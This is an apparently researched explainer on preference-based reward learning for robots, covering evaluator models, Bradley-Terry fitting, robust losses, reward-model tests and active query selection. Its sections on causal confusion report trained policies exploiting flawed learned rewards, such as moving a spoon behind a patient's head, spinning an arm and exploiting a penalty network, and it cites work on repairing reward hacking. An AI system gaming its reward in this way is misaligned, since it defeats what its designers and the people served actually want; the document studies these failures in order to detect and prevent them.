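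Training participants in regret didn't carry over to a new task with a spaceship. The researchers blame fatigue, since these participants found it harder to focus than those trained in partial return. But the regret-trained participants rated their difficulty focusing at only 2.4 out of 7, so fatigue may not be the whole explanation. Their answers also had less room to improve, because the control group's answers already matched regret fairly well.

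The training and rewording results are less certain than their significance tests suggest. The tests treated answers as independent observations, although each person gave about 50. In the first training experiment, the researchers also excluded 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the groups may have differed in how attentive they were.

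### Better data or obedient answers

In most of these comparisons, the intervention led to near-perfect policies more often. The researchers graded the policies against the reward that participants had learned, so the improvement was not just closer agreement with a formula. The exception was training in partial return in the original task. Participants' answers matched the formula much better, but the learned rewards were worse than the control group's because the randomly chosen pairs contained too few segments that ended early. Adding 50 pairs that contained such segments, with synthetic labels, helped.

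Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. They could easily check this in their experiments because everyone worked from the same list of reward values. No such list exists for how gently a robot should fold a shirt, and there a taught rule could override a sensible objection. The partial-return training told people not to base their choice of a path on whether it "looks like it might achieve a higher score in the future". People trained in partial return rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned at an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained in regret.

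There is still a good argument for asking the narrower question. Reinforcement learning adds up future rewards itself, so an evaluator who also allows for the future may cause the program to count it twice. Christiano and colleagues similarly told their contractors to judge only events they saw. But an evaluator following this rule must prefer the car heading for the wall, and the program learns that crashes are bad only if another clip contains one. Also, once people have been trained to answer by a formula, their agreement with it no longer shows that it describes what they want, so people who never learned the rule should judge the finished robot.

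### What the evaluator thinks the robot can do

Regret compares the robot with a perfect one, but evaluators may not know what perfect behavior looks like, especially if they can see only part of the scene. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a score between partial return and regret that also accounts for the value of the segment's last state and action. This score assumes only that the evaluator understands how the policy being judged behaves, which people can partly work out from the clips.

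Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that evaluators imagine what the robot will do next, rightly or wrongly, and answer accordingly. In their model, V and Q are the values that would result if the robot followed the policy the evaluator imagines. Leaving out the discount on later steps, a segment's score is:

score = sum over all steps of Q(s, a) − V(s)

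If the evaluator imagines a perfect robot, this is regret with its sign reversed. Otherwise, the evaluator may give different answers. Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if the evaluator chooses it and the trained car still steers imprecisely, the car may go over the edge. An evaluator who underestimates the car teaches it to take the inland road unnecessarily.

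According to Dandekar and colleagues, an evaluator's ideal beliefs are those that lead to answers producing the best policy the robot can reach after training. They also show that, in a simplified setting, if an evaluator misjudges an action's value by δ, the trained policy's expected return falls by at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now. With γ at 0.99, a misjudgment of 1 point could lower the expected return by up to 100 points.

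The researchers tested this with synthetic labels on a grid containing a goal and two cliff cells. They forced the robot to make a fixed share of its moves at random and varied the share that the simulated evaluator assumed. The table shows the average return after training.

| Robot's random moves | Evaluator assumes a perfect robot | Evaluator knows the true share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 7.92 |
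| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Dandekar and colleagues conclude that labelers should often not assume the robot is perfect. Their results support this for the two clumsiest robots, which had 30% and 50% random moves. Both learned to walk too close to the cliffs when evaluators assumed they were perfect, although the loss at 30% was small. The robot with 10% random moves did better when evaluators assumed it was perfect than when they knew its true error rate. Partly correcting the assumption could also be worse than leaving it uncorrected. For the robot with 50% random moves, an evaluator who assumed 10% produced a return of −10.91.

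To test whether real people's answers depend on such beliefs, the researchers asked participants to compare 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group. The group that saw the crash preferred cautious driving more than the group that saw good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third group. The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

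Written comments suggest the videos changed what people thought of the car. But a crash video could also make people more cautious about driving in general, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling evaluators about the robot's known limits and regularly showing them its latest behavior. In their theory, evaluators should judge by what the robot will be able to do after training. Telling them about known limits fits this well, since a car that can't turn sharply will still have that limit after training. Showing them the latest behavior could mislead them early on, because an arm that can barely reach a can today may handle it easily once trained.

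## Fitting a reward model and testing it

Even if the evaluator judges carefully and the program is built on the right assumption about what the answers mean, the program still has to turn a few hundred choices between clips into a reward for every moment the robot could experience. Many different rewards fit the same choices. Some lead to good behavior and others to terrible behavior, and the usual measure of fit doesn't reliably tell them apart.

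### The fitting procedure

The program uses the Bradley–Terry rule to predict each recorded answer, then measures how far off the predictions are. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss. For one pair of clips it is:

loss = −[v_A × ln P(A preferred to B) + v_B × ln P(B preferred to A)]

Here v_A and v_B are the votes for clips A and B. They are 1 and 0 if the evaluator chose A, 0 and 1 if the evaluator chose B, and 0.5 each for a tie. In the soda-can example, the model predicted a 0.73 chance that the evaluator would choose clip A. The loss is 0.31 if the evaluator chose A and 1.31 if the evaluator chose B. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two, 0.81. The loss for a tie would be lowest, at 0.69, if the model assigned both clips the same total reward.

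The program then adjusts the model to lower the loss over all the answers. Each answer pushes the gap between the two totals wider or narrower, with a strength and direction given by v_A − P. This value is 0.27 (wider) if the evaluator chose A and −0.73 (narrower) if the evaluator chose B. An answer that the model already predicts with near certainty has almost no effect.

Christiano and colleagues built four more steps around this calculation:

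1. **Resample.** The program draws as many answers as the database holds, with replacement, so some answers appear several times and others not at all. By default it does this three times and trains a separate network on each sample. The three networks form an *ensemble*.
2. **Hold out data.** For each network, the program sets aside a fraction 1/e of the answers, about 37%, and uses them only for checking. This is also the share that a sample drawn with replacement misses on average. With 700 answers, it comes to about 258.
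3. **Regularize.** The program adds a penalty on the squares of the network's weights, which discourages it from memorizing individual answers. It tunes the penalty to keep the loss on held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on training answers. In some tasks the researchers also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.
4. **Normalize and average.** The program rescales each network's output separately before averaging the three. Otherwise, the network with the largest numbers would dominate the average.

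The networks for the robot tasks were small, with two layers of 64 units. Disagreement within the ensemble can also help choose the next pairs to show people.

### Limiting the damage from one slip

Under the plain Bradley–Terry rule, a single mistaken answer can have far too much influence. Suppose the model correctly scores clip A 10 points above clip B, but the evaluator presses the wrong key. That answer adds 10 to the loss, about as much as 32 correct answers that the model had each given a probability of 0.73.

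Assuming that one answer in ten is random prevents this. The assumption keeps every prediction between 0.05 and 0.95, so no answer can add more than −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. The table shows what happens when the evaluator rejects the clip that the model favors.

| Lead of the rejected clip | Loss, plain rule | Loss with allowance | Pull, plain rule | Pull with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
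| 1 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 2.38 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 2.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.99 | 1.00 | under 0.001 |

The gradient matters more than the loss because it determines how much the model changes. With the allowance for evaluator error, an answer that contradicts a very confident prediction produces almost no gradient. The designers want this when the evaluator has made a mistake. But the evaluator's correction is just as weak when the model is wrong, for example because its training data included no collisions and it predicts a high total reward for a clip that ends in one.

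In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) replace cross-entropy with a loss that also levels off. The loss is 1 minus the average of y × tanh(α × (R_A − R_B)), where y is 1 if the evaluator chose A and −1 if the evaluator chose B, and α sets how quickly the curve flattens. They prove that, as α grows without limit, random errors don't change the best-fitting reward if the evaluator is more likely to be right than wrong on every pair. The proof therefore doesn't cover the camera-angle mistakes that an evaluator makes the same way every time.

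The researchers tested their loss in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing simulator, on 1,429 pairs of drives labeled by lap time. The program learned one number, the reward for progress along the track, while the other parts of the reward stayed fixed. Training with cross-entropy gave 0.5, because the large pulls from pairs it couldn't fit canceled those from the pairs it could. Training with the new loss gave 7.0, and the resulting policy averaged 271 seconds per lap, compared with 278 for the cross-entropy policy. But the researchers used plain cross-entropy, without the 10% allowance. The allowance also weakens the pull of badly mispredicted answers, so it might have closed part of the gap.

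When many people supply the answers, stronger regularization may help. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) makes each network compress its input into a summary and penalizes summaries that stray from a fixed bell-shaped distribution. This keeps the rewards in a narrow range. The ensemble gives more weight to the networks whose summaries stray furthest, on the reasoning that a network with no information about an input would stay at the default. A very strong penalty worked best, contrary to usual practice. The method recovered much of the performance that an existing algorithm lost when 100 simulated annotators replaced a perfect one. The annotators had different error rates, up to 20%, and some gave more weight to the end of a clip. But they all judged by the same true reward, so the test doesn't cover people who want different things.

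### Chosen features or a neural network

A reward model doesn't have to be a neural network. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, a software library for learning robot rewards from comparisons, use a weighted sum of features that a designer chooses:

reward = w_1 × feature 1 + w_2 × feature 2 + …

For an arm carrying a cup, the features might be progress toward the table and jerkiness. Only the weights are unknown, so the program can track how probable each set of weights is and update those probabilities after every answer.

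Suppose there are two equally likely candidates for the reward weights, and both give progress a weight of 1. The "tolerant" candidate gives jerkiness a weight of −0.1, and the "careful" one gives it −1. Clip A has 3 units of progress and 2 of jerkiness, while clip B has 2 units of progress and no jerkiness. The tolerant weights give A a total of 2.8 and B a total of 2, so they predict a 31% chance that the person chooses B. The careful weights give A a total of 1 and B a total of 2, so they predict a 73% chance. If the person chooses B, the probability of the careful weights rises from 50% to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.31), or 70%. The designer can use these probabilities to see the program's current estimate of the jerkiness weight.

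Bıyık and colleagues assume the reward is a weighted sum of features mainly because it keeps this calculation manageable. Their features can also describe a whole trajectory, such as the arm's smallest distance from a person, which a sum of rewards for each moment can't express.

The main weakness of hand-chosen features is that the designer has to think of every one that matters. If no feature measures how hard the arm presses on someone's skin, the program can't learn to press gently, no matter how many comparisons people answer. A neural network that takes in raw sensor readings or images doesn't need a list of features. Christiano and colleagues note that a simpler model could have represented the true rewards in their eight robot tasks, but they used networks so that the same method would also work for behavior like the backflip.

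That flexibility usually requires more data. Muslimani and colleagues trained both kinds of model on human answers and graded the resulting policies by each task's own measure of success.

| Task | Reward model | Pairs | Policy from learned reward | Policy from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landing on the pad | Weights for 8 features | 148 | 70% | 100% |
| Reacher, total reward | Neural network | about 9,900 per person | −23.3 | −3.5 |
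| Hopper, total reward | Neural network | about 5,700 per person | 1,011 | 2,540 |

The figures are for the new loss. Cross-entropy scored somewhat lower on all three tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The tasks are too different to compare features and networks directly. The pairs for Reacher and Hopper also came from ratings of single clips, so each rating appears in many pairs, and thousands of pairs hold less information than the same number of independent comparisons would. Even so, 148 answers were enough to learn much of the reward once a designer had supplied the right eight features, while networks trained on thousands of pairs remained well short of the true reward. The 2017 robots did better with only 700 answers, but their evaluators kept judging new behavior as the policy improved.

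### Which moment earned the preference

A preference covers a whole clip, while the reward model has to score single moments. The two rewards below show the problem.

| Moment | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper is near the can | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gripper closes on the can | 2 | 0 |
| Can leaves the bench | 0 | 2 |

In clip A, the gripper is near the can for two moments, closes on it and lifts it. In clip B, the gripper stays near the can for four moments. Both rewards give A a total of 3 and B a total of 2, so both predict a 0.73 chance of choosing A. The two rewards also agree on every other pair in which each clip shows both the grasp and the lift, or neither.

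These rewards would lead to very different policies. Under Reward 1, a robot can collect 2 points repeatedly by opening and closing its gripper on the can without lifting it, while under Reward 2 it has to lift the can to get those points. To tell the rewards apart, the evaluator needs a clip that ends between the grasp and the lift, or one in which the gripper closes and then opens again.

Sufficiently varied comparisons remove most of the ambiguity in the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that if people follow the Bradley–Terry rule exactly, unlimited comparisons of segments of every length, down to single steps, determine the reward for every step possible in the robot's environment.

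Comparisons of complete runs determine less about the reward, even with unlimited comparisons, but the remaining ambiguity is mostly harmless. Suppose the person cares about the lift, and some runs show the gripper closing and then opening again. Reward 1 can then fit the person's answers only if it subtracts 2 points when the gripper opens. The robot gets 2 points early for the grasp and loses them if it lets go, so the best policy is the same as under Reward 2. This kind of change to the reward is called *potential shaping*.

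Real projects collect a limited number of comparisons between clips of similar length. Skalse and colleagues leave open how limits on length affect their results. Comparisons also give no information about steps that can't happen in the training environment. If the gripper never slips in the simulator, the learned reward for a slip on the real robot is arbitrary.

The longer the trajectories being compared, the harder it is to tell which moments determined a person's preference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) still uses complete trajectories, because preferences between short segments are harder to interpret. Partial return, the sum of rewards within a segment, is a poor model of how people judge short segments.

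Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined how a standard reward model distributes reward within a clip. On simulated tasks such as closing a box, it gave nearly the same reward to every moment. On a peg-pulling task, more than 40% of moments had a true reward close to zero, but the model put most of them near the middle of the scale. The researchers attribute this to the loss, which they say stops separating two clips once the preferred one is ahead. In fact, the loss keeps separating them, but more weakly as the lead grows. A more important cause may be that the model scores a clip by summing its rewards. Each preference then affects the reward of every moment in the clip equally, so the model can tell moments apart only when they appear in different combinations across clips.

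Their remedy uses one expert demonstration. The program measures how far each moment in a clip is from the most similar moment in the demonstration, gives closer moments more weight, and puts the weighted sum into the Bradley–Terry rule. With 200 synthetic labels, the average success rate over eight tasks rose from 42% to 69%. With 200 human labels, the method succeeded 56% of the time on one task and 70% on another, compared with 19% and 40% for the better of two rival methods. That test didn't include the standard reward model.

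This remedy suits tasks in which a few good moments decide the outcome, but it could backfire when a bad moment decides it. A collision doesn't resemble anything in an expert demonstration, so the program would give it little weight, even if the evaluator rejected the clip because of it.

### Accurate predictions and bad policies

A reward model can also rely on a feature that only correlates with what the evaluator cares about, a problem called *causal confusion*. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using three main simulated tasks: reaching a target with a robot arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

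An expert policy, made to act at random for 0% to 100% of its steps, produced 324 trajectories of varying quality. A program compared every pair using the true reward, producing 52,326 error-free labels. A reward model was fitted to these labels, tested on pairs from 60 separate trajectories, and used to train a policy.

| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success, policy from learned reward | Success, policy from true reward |
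|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth, which is smallest when the spoon arrives. The learned reward depends on the signed difference between their positions. If the spoon is 20 cm in front of the mouth, both measures are 20, and at the mouth both are 0. But 10 cm behind the mouth, the distance is 10 and the signed difference is −10, so the learned reward is higher there than at the mouth. Nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front, where the two measures agree. The trained robot moved the spoon toward the patient's head and even behind it.

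The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin very fast, because the training data contained a slight correlation between speed and reward. The scratching robot turned the last part of its arm in circles near the itch. In each case, the bad policy scored higher under the learned reward than the successful policy trained on the true reward. For feeding, the totals were 277 and 124. So the training algorithm had optimized the learned reward successfully, and the reward itself was at fault.

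More data helped the feeding robot, whose success rate rose from 6% with 780 pairs to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. It barely helped the other two. Tien and colleagues also varied several other conditions:

- **Irrelevant inputs.** Removing the arm's joint angles and speeds from the reward model's input greatly improved reaching. It didn't help feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the model needed.
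- **Random mistakes.** A simulated evaluator who made occasional mistakes, mostly on close pairs, produced much worse policies, although test accuracy stayed high. In one test, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, and adding more data with the same error rate seemed to make things worse. Random mistakes therefore don't always cancel out harmlessly.
- **Missing inputs.** When the reward model couldn't detect the food, feeding success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy that couldn't detect the food either, but trained on the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time.
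- **A ready-made feature.** Scratching requires contact, movement and limited force all at once. The network had all this information but never learned to combine it. Success rose sharply when the researchers added an input showing whether the robot had just scratched.
- **A larger network.** This gave no consistent improvement.
- **New comparisons during training.** The researchers added trajectories from the latest policy in 50 rounds and labeled them. Test error stayed low and the policy stayed poor.
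- **A penalty for unfamiliar behavior.** They subtracted points when the robot strayed from the training data, as judged by another network. The robot exploited that network too, and performance got worse.

The training trajectories were all degraded versions of one expert's behavior, which probably made these failures more likely. Collecting clips from many different policies would cover a wider range of behavior. But the main experiment had perfect labels, and far more of them than most projects could collect, so human error can't explain the failures.

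In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) deliberately tied color to size in a simulation. A robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, which always had the same color during training. The researchers then swapped the colors and tested the reward models again. On the task of picking up the cube, accuracy fell from 98% to 54% for a model that received the objects' states. It fell from 83% to 17% for a model that received camera images, so the image model usually preferred the wrong cube. On a pulling task, the image model's accuracy fell from 100% to 5%.

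Their remedy is to record a reason with each answer, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the reward model's internal representation, and fitting makes differences along that direction explain the preference. When the reward model was trained on four tasks together, some with red larger cubes and some with blue, its accuracy at picking the preferred trajectory from images after the swap was 96% with reasons and 53% without. In another test, which used object states, accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the answers had reasons. A program generated all the preferences and reasons, and real people's reasons may be vague or wrong. But giving reasons adds little work, since an evaluator usually has one in mind.

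Accuracy on test pairs can't rule out these failures, because it is an average over behavior like that in the training data, while training searches for a policy that scores as high as possible. Suppose a reward model is exactly right except in one situation, which it overrates by 5 points. If that situation makes up one in 10,000 steps in the data, the average error is only 0.0005 points, but a policy that learns to stay in it for 100 steps collects 500 undeserved points. Even a smaller average error wouldn't guarantee a good policy unless something also limited how far the policy could move from the data.

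### Tests before training

Training a policy on the learned reward and watching it is the most direct test of that reward, but it's slow and comes late. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) also points out that if the robot fails, it may not be clear whether the reward or the training algorithm was at fault. Several quicker checks can catch bad rewards before policy training.

Accuracy on held-out answers is the easiest check to run. It can reveal memorization, careless labels and a model that is too simple. The held-out pairs should come from separate runs, as they did in Tien and colleagues' experiments, because clips from one run can look nearly identical. The feeding reward passed this test easily even with pairs from separate runs.

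*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a related check, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which scores how well a reward ranks trajectories. Without ties, the score is the fraction of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, minus the fraction they rank differently. It runs from −1 to 1, and 90 agreements out of 100 give 0.8. The score also works for rewards written by hand. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 specialists to tune the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander. The six who saw the score after every change produced rewards whose policies landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were small and results varied widely, but the score apparently helped people find better rewards without training anything.

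*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) prefers this score to training policies partly because it covers the whole ranking of trajectories, not just the top. That helps detect general misunderstandings, but training pushes a policy toward the trajectories the reward ranks highest. Without ties, the feeding reward's 97.6% accuracy corresponds to a score of 0.95. The quality of the test therefore depends on its trajectories. For their own labels, Muslimani and colleagues used clips from robots trained on several different rewards, which gives more variety than one expert with added noise.

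If the true reward is available, researchers can compare it with the learned one directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proposes a distance called EPIC, which ignores differences that can't change the best policy. If the distance is small, a policy trained on the learned reward should do nearly as well as possible. The comparison is mainly useful on benchmarks, because people learn rewards from comparisons when they can't write the true one.

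The measured distance between a learned reward and the true one also depends on which states are used to calculate it. Tien and colleagues compared two rewards for a feeding task, one fitted to perfect labels and one to labels with random mistakes. The reward fitted to flawed labels was closer to the true reward on the training data (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the states that policies visited during training (0.164 against 0.130). *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC also scores physically impossible steps, where a learned reward is unreliable. Its alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to stay close to realistic, familiar steps, and it predicted policy performance better in simulated tests. But DARD could miss errors that a policy would find by taking unfamiliar steps.

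Two checks on a reward model don't require the true reward. A *saliency map* shows how the reward would change if each input changed slightly. In the feeding task, the reward kept increasing in the same direction past the mouth, when it should have started decreasing there. An engineer who knew what to look for could have spotted this before training. The other check is to change something in a recording that shouldn't matter, such as the color of a cube, and see whether the reward changes. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* used both methods and found surprising behavior in learned rewards, but warns that some of it may not stop a policy from succeeding. The second check can also miss a flaw if nobody thinks of the right thing to change.

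An engineer can also test the reward by recording failures like those above and checking that they score badly. For example, the engineer can steer the simulated spoon behind the patient's head, make the arm spin, or open and close the gripper on the can without lifting it. If any of these scores higher than a successful run, the reward isn't ready, and the recordings can go to the evaluator as new queries. This takes a few minutes per failure, but it covers only failures someone has imagined, and a policy in training will produce many more.

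## Choosing which pairs to ask about

If 1,000 candidate rewards are equally likely, identifying the right one takes about ten comparisons even when every answer rules out half of those remaining. Randomly chosen pairs usually require many more. If one clip shows an arm carrying a cup steadily and the other shows it throwing the cup, every plausible reward predicts the same choice, so the answer adds almost no information. If the clips look alike, the answer is nearly random and also adds little. Many programs therefore score a large number of candidate pairs and show people only those whose answers are expected to be most informative.

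### How programs score a pair

Christiano and colleagues used the disagreement within their ensemble of three reward models. For every pair they showed, the program drew about ten candidates. Each model predicted the chance that the evaluator would prefer clip A, and the program picked the pairs with the most varied predictions:

disagreement = variance of the models' predictions of P(A preferred to B)

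Other rules use the probability that the program tracks for each set of reward weights. Each update multiplies it by the chance those weights gave to the answer, so the total falls below 1 until the program rescales it. Sadigh and colleagues proposed in 2017 to choose the pair with the largest expected fall, a rule called *volume removal*. Let p_A be the average predicted chance that the person chooses A, and p_B the same for B. Answer A removes 1 − p_A of the total and answer B removes 1 − p_B, so on average:

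volume removed = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) = 1 − p_A² − p_B²

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proposed *information gain* instead, which is the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a choice between two clips, with probability p for one of them, entropy is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the answer is certain. The score of a pair is then:

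information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

The first term is the program's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is how unsure the person would be, averaged over the possible weights. A pair scores well when the program can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently.

The table shows scores for four trajectory pairs in the earlier example of the arm carrying a cup, assuming the tolerant weights (−0.1 for jerkiness) and the careful weights (−1) are equally likely.

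| Clip A compared with clip B | Chance of A, tolerant | Chance of A, careful | Disagreement | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 more progress, 4.9 more jerkiness | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
| 1 more progress, 2 more jerkiness | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.13 bits |
| 2.2 more progress, equal jerkiness | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Almost identical | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

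For the first pair, the average prediction is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each set of weights gives one answer a 90% probability, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the information gain is 0.53 bits. Either answer raises the probability of one set of weights from 50% to 90%. For the almost identical pair, the answer is just as uncertain, but both sets of weights give each answer a 50% probability, so the answer can't help tell them apart.

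Volume removal gives both of these pairs its highest possible score because it depends only on the average prediction. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same clip twice always gets the highest score. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search tends to stop at a lower-scoring pair. The pairs it finds can still be very hard to judge. For example, to learn how fast a robot should reach for a plate, the program might ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second is better.

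### Testing the questions on people

Bıyık and colleagues compared two rules for choosing questions, volume removal and information gain, in two simulations and on a physical robot. Fifteen people took part in the simulations, which showed a driving task and a robot tossing an object into baskets. Another part of the study had 12 people watch a Fetch robot, which has an arm on a mobile base. Participants first ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. They then answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced which question.

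Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier than the volume-removal questions in all three settings, and the difference was significant in both simulations. Volume removal produced several pairs that people couldn't tell apart. At the end, participants in the simulations watched the best trajectory under each learned reward and tended to prefer the one from information gain. The researchers skipped this step for the Fetch robot because computing its trajectories would have taken too long.

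The human study compared information gain only with volume removal. In a separate test with simulated evaluators, information gain led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, but only slightly fewer than choosing pairs at random. Much of information gain's advantage in the human study may therefore come from avoiding the near-identical pairs that volume removal tends to select.

An "about equal" button fixes part of the problem with volume removal. The researchers' model assumes people can't notice very small differences in reward. At their chosen setting, it predicts a 46% chance of "about equal" when two clips have the same reward, so identical clips no longer get the top score. Information gain still learned faster than volume removal in all four simulated tasks, with or without the button.

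The score can also determine when to stop asking questions. The program subtracts a penalty for the person's time, such as 0.05 bits, from each pair's information gain, and stops when no pair's gain exceeds its penalty. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this is optimal under their assumptions, but the calculation depends on the model of how people answer. If the model overestimates how informative their answers are, the program may stop before it has learned enough.

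These rules choose each pair without planning later ones, because finding the best sequence is computationally intractable. Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof that choosing pairs this way loses little when the rule is information gain. However, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, cite a later paper from Bıyık's group for the statement that no such guarantee is known.

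### Batches and waiting time

The program also has to choose pairs quickly enough for a person to keep answering. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024) measured how long it takes to choose questions by information gain. Choosing one at a time took 36 seconds per question for a simulated car and 146 seconds for a simulated swimming robot, and it was too slow to use for a simulated Fetch arm. Choosing ten at once took about 3 to 4 seconds per question. For 60 questions about the swimming robot, the wait would fall from almost two and a half hours to about three minutes. Several people could also answer different questions from the batch at the same time.

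The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of batches because the one-at-a-time program searched over all possible motor commands, while the batch program chose from 500,000 prepared pairs. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge this, but they expect batches to remain faster because the program updates its probabilities only once every ten answers.

The ten highest-scoring pairs often ask nearly the same question, so a good batch also needs variety. Checking every possible batch of ten from just 200 pairs would mean scoring about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ batches. The researchers instead use a *determinantal point process*, a mathematical model that favors sets of valuable but dissimilar items. For two questions with information gains q₁ and q₂, and a similarity S between 0 and 1, the score is:

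score = q₁² × q₂² × (1 − S²)

Two questions worth 0.5 bits each, with a similarity of 0.95, score 0.006 as a pair. Replacing one with a question worth only 0.3 bits, but with a similarity of 0.2 to the other, raises the score to 0.022. The program builds the batch one question at a time, each time adding the one that most raises the score of the whole set.

The tests used five simulated tasks, with 100 random reward functions for each, and simulated evaluators who never made mistakes. The method learned fastest on four tasks. A simpler method, which repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and discards the less informative one, learned fastest on the fifth. Taking the ten highest-scoring questions did worst overall.

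Ten people then answered 150 questions in each of two simulated tasks. The learned reward produced sensible driving after 70 answers, but the study had no comparison group and chose its questions by volume removal instead of information gain. Participants' preferences differed. One preferred hitting another car to leaving the road, while another regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable to keep up speed.

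### Plausible trajectories

The most informative pair can look absurd. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) includes a driving-simulator question, chosen for information gain, that compares a car repeatedly crashing into another car with one leaving the road and starting to drive backward. The answer shows how the person weighs collisions against staying on the road, but not which of two normal driving styles they prefer.

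Katz and colleagues therefore choose two sets of weights and show the best trajectory under each. To pick the weights, the program maximizes:

p(w₁) × p(w₂) + μ × distance between w₁ and w₂

The first part favors weights that fit the answers so far, the second favors weights that differ, and μ sets the balance between the two. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions chosen this way. The study tested whether a neural network could learn a feature missing from the designer's list, so it doesn't show whether plausible trajectories lead to better answers than strange ones.

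Weights can also differ without affecting what the robot does. If a cup-carrying arm's motors always move smoothly, the tolerant and careful weights lead to the same behavior, and questions about jerkiness are wasted. Ellis and colleagues describe a rule that Wilde and colleagues proposed in 2020, called *maximum regret*, which scores two sets of weights by how much it would matter to confuse them:

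score = p(w₁) × p(w₂) × (loss under w₁ from using w₂'s best trajectory + loss under w₂ from using w₁'s)

Suppose the best trajectory under the tolerant weights makes 3 units of progress with 5 units of jerkiness, and the best under the careful weights makes 2 units of progress with no jerkiness. Using the wrong trajectory would lose 0.5 points under the tolerant weights and 4 under the careful ones. The score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 4.5, or about 1.1, and the program would show the person these two trajectories. If both sets of weights had the same best trajectory, the score would be 0.

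This rule requires finding the best trajectory for any set of weights, which takes a lot of computation for a complex robot. Ellis and colleagues offer a more general approach, in which the designer chooses a measure of how closely two rewards agree, such as how similarly they rank trajectories. The program then picks the pair whose answer should leave the remaining plausible rewards in closest agreement. The measure can use trajectories from a different robot, so the program can learn a reward for one robot from people's answers about another.

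The researchers tested this in a simulated feeding task, asking questions about a Sawyer arm to learn where a Jaco arm should hold a spoon. Over 100 runs, choosing questions by any of the three agreement measures produced better rewards than choosing them by information gain. But a program answered the questions, and the researchers graded the learned rewards without training policies on them. Information gain remains a sensible choice when nobody knows yet where the robot will use the reward.

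### Pairs from different stages of a task

Many robot tasks have steps that must be done in order, such as grasping a window's handle and then pulling it. Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, argue that comparing a clip of the arm approaching the handle with one of it pulling reveals little about how to do either step. When the researchers themselves labeled random pairs from successful attempts, they usually preferred the clip from later in the task.

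Choosing pairs at random can waste most of the comparisons. In a simple model with 100 stages, the robot chooses one of five actions at each stage and always moves on to the next. Only about one random pair in 100 compares two actions from the same stage. If people strongly prefer some stages to others, the remaining pairs mostly reveal which stages they like. That doesn't help the robot choose actions, because it has to go through every stage anyway.

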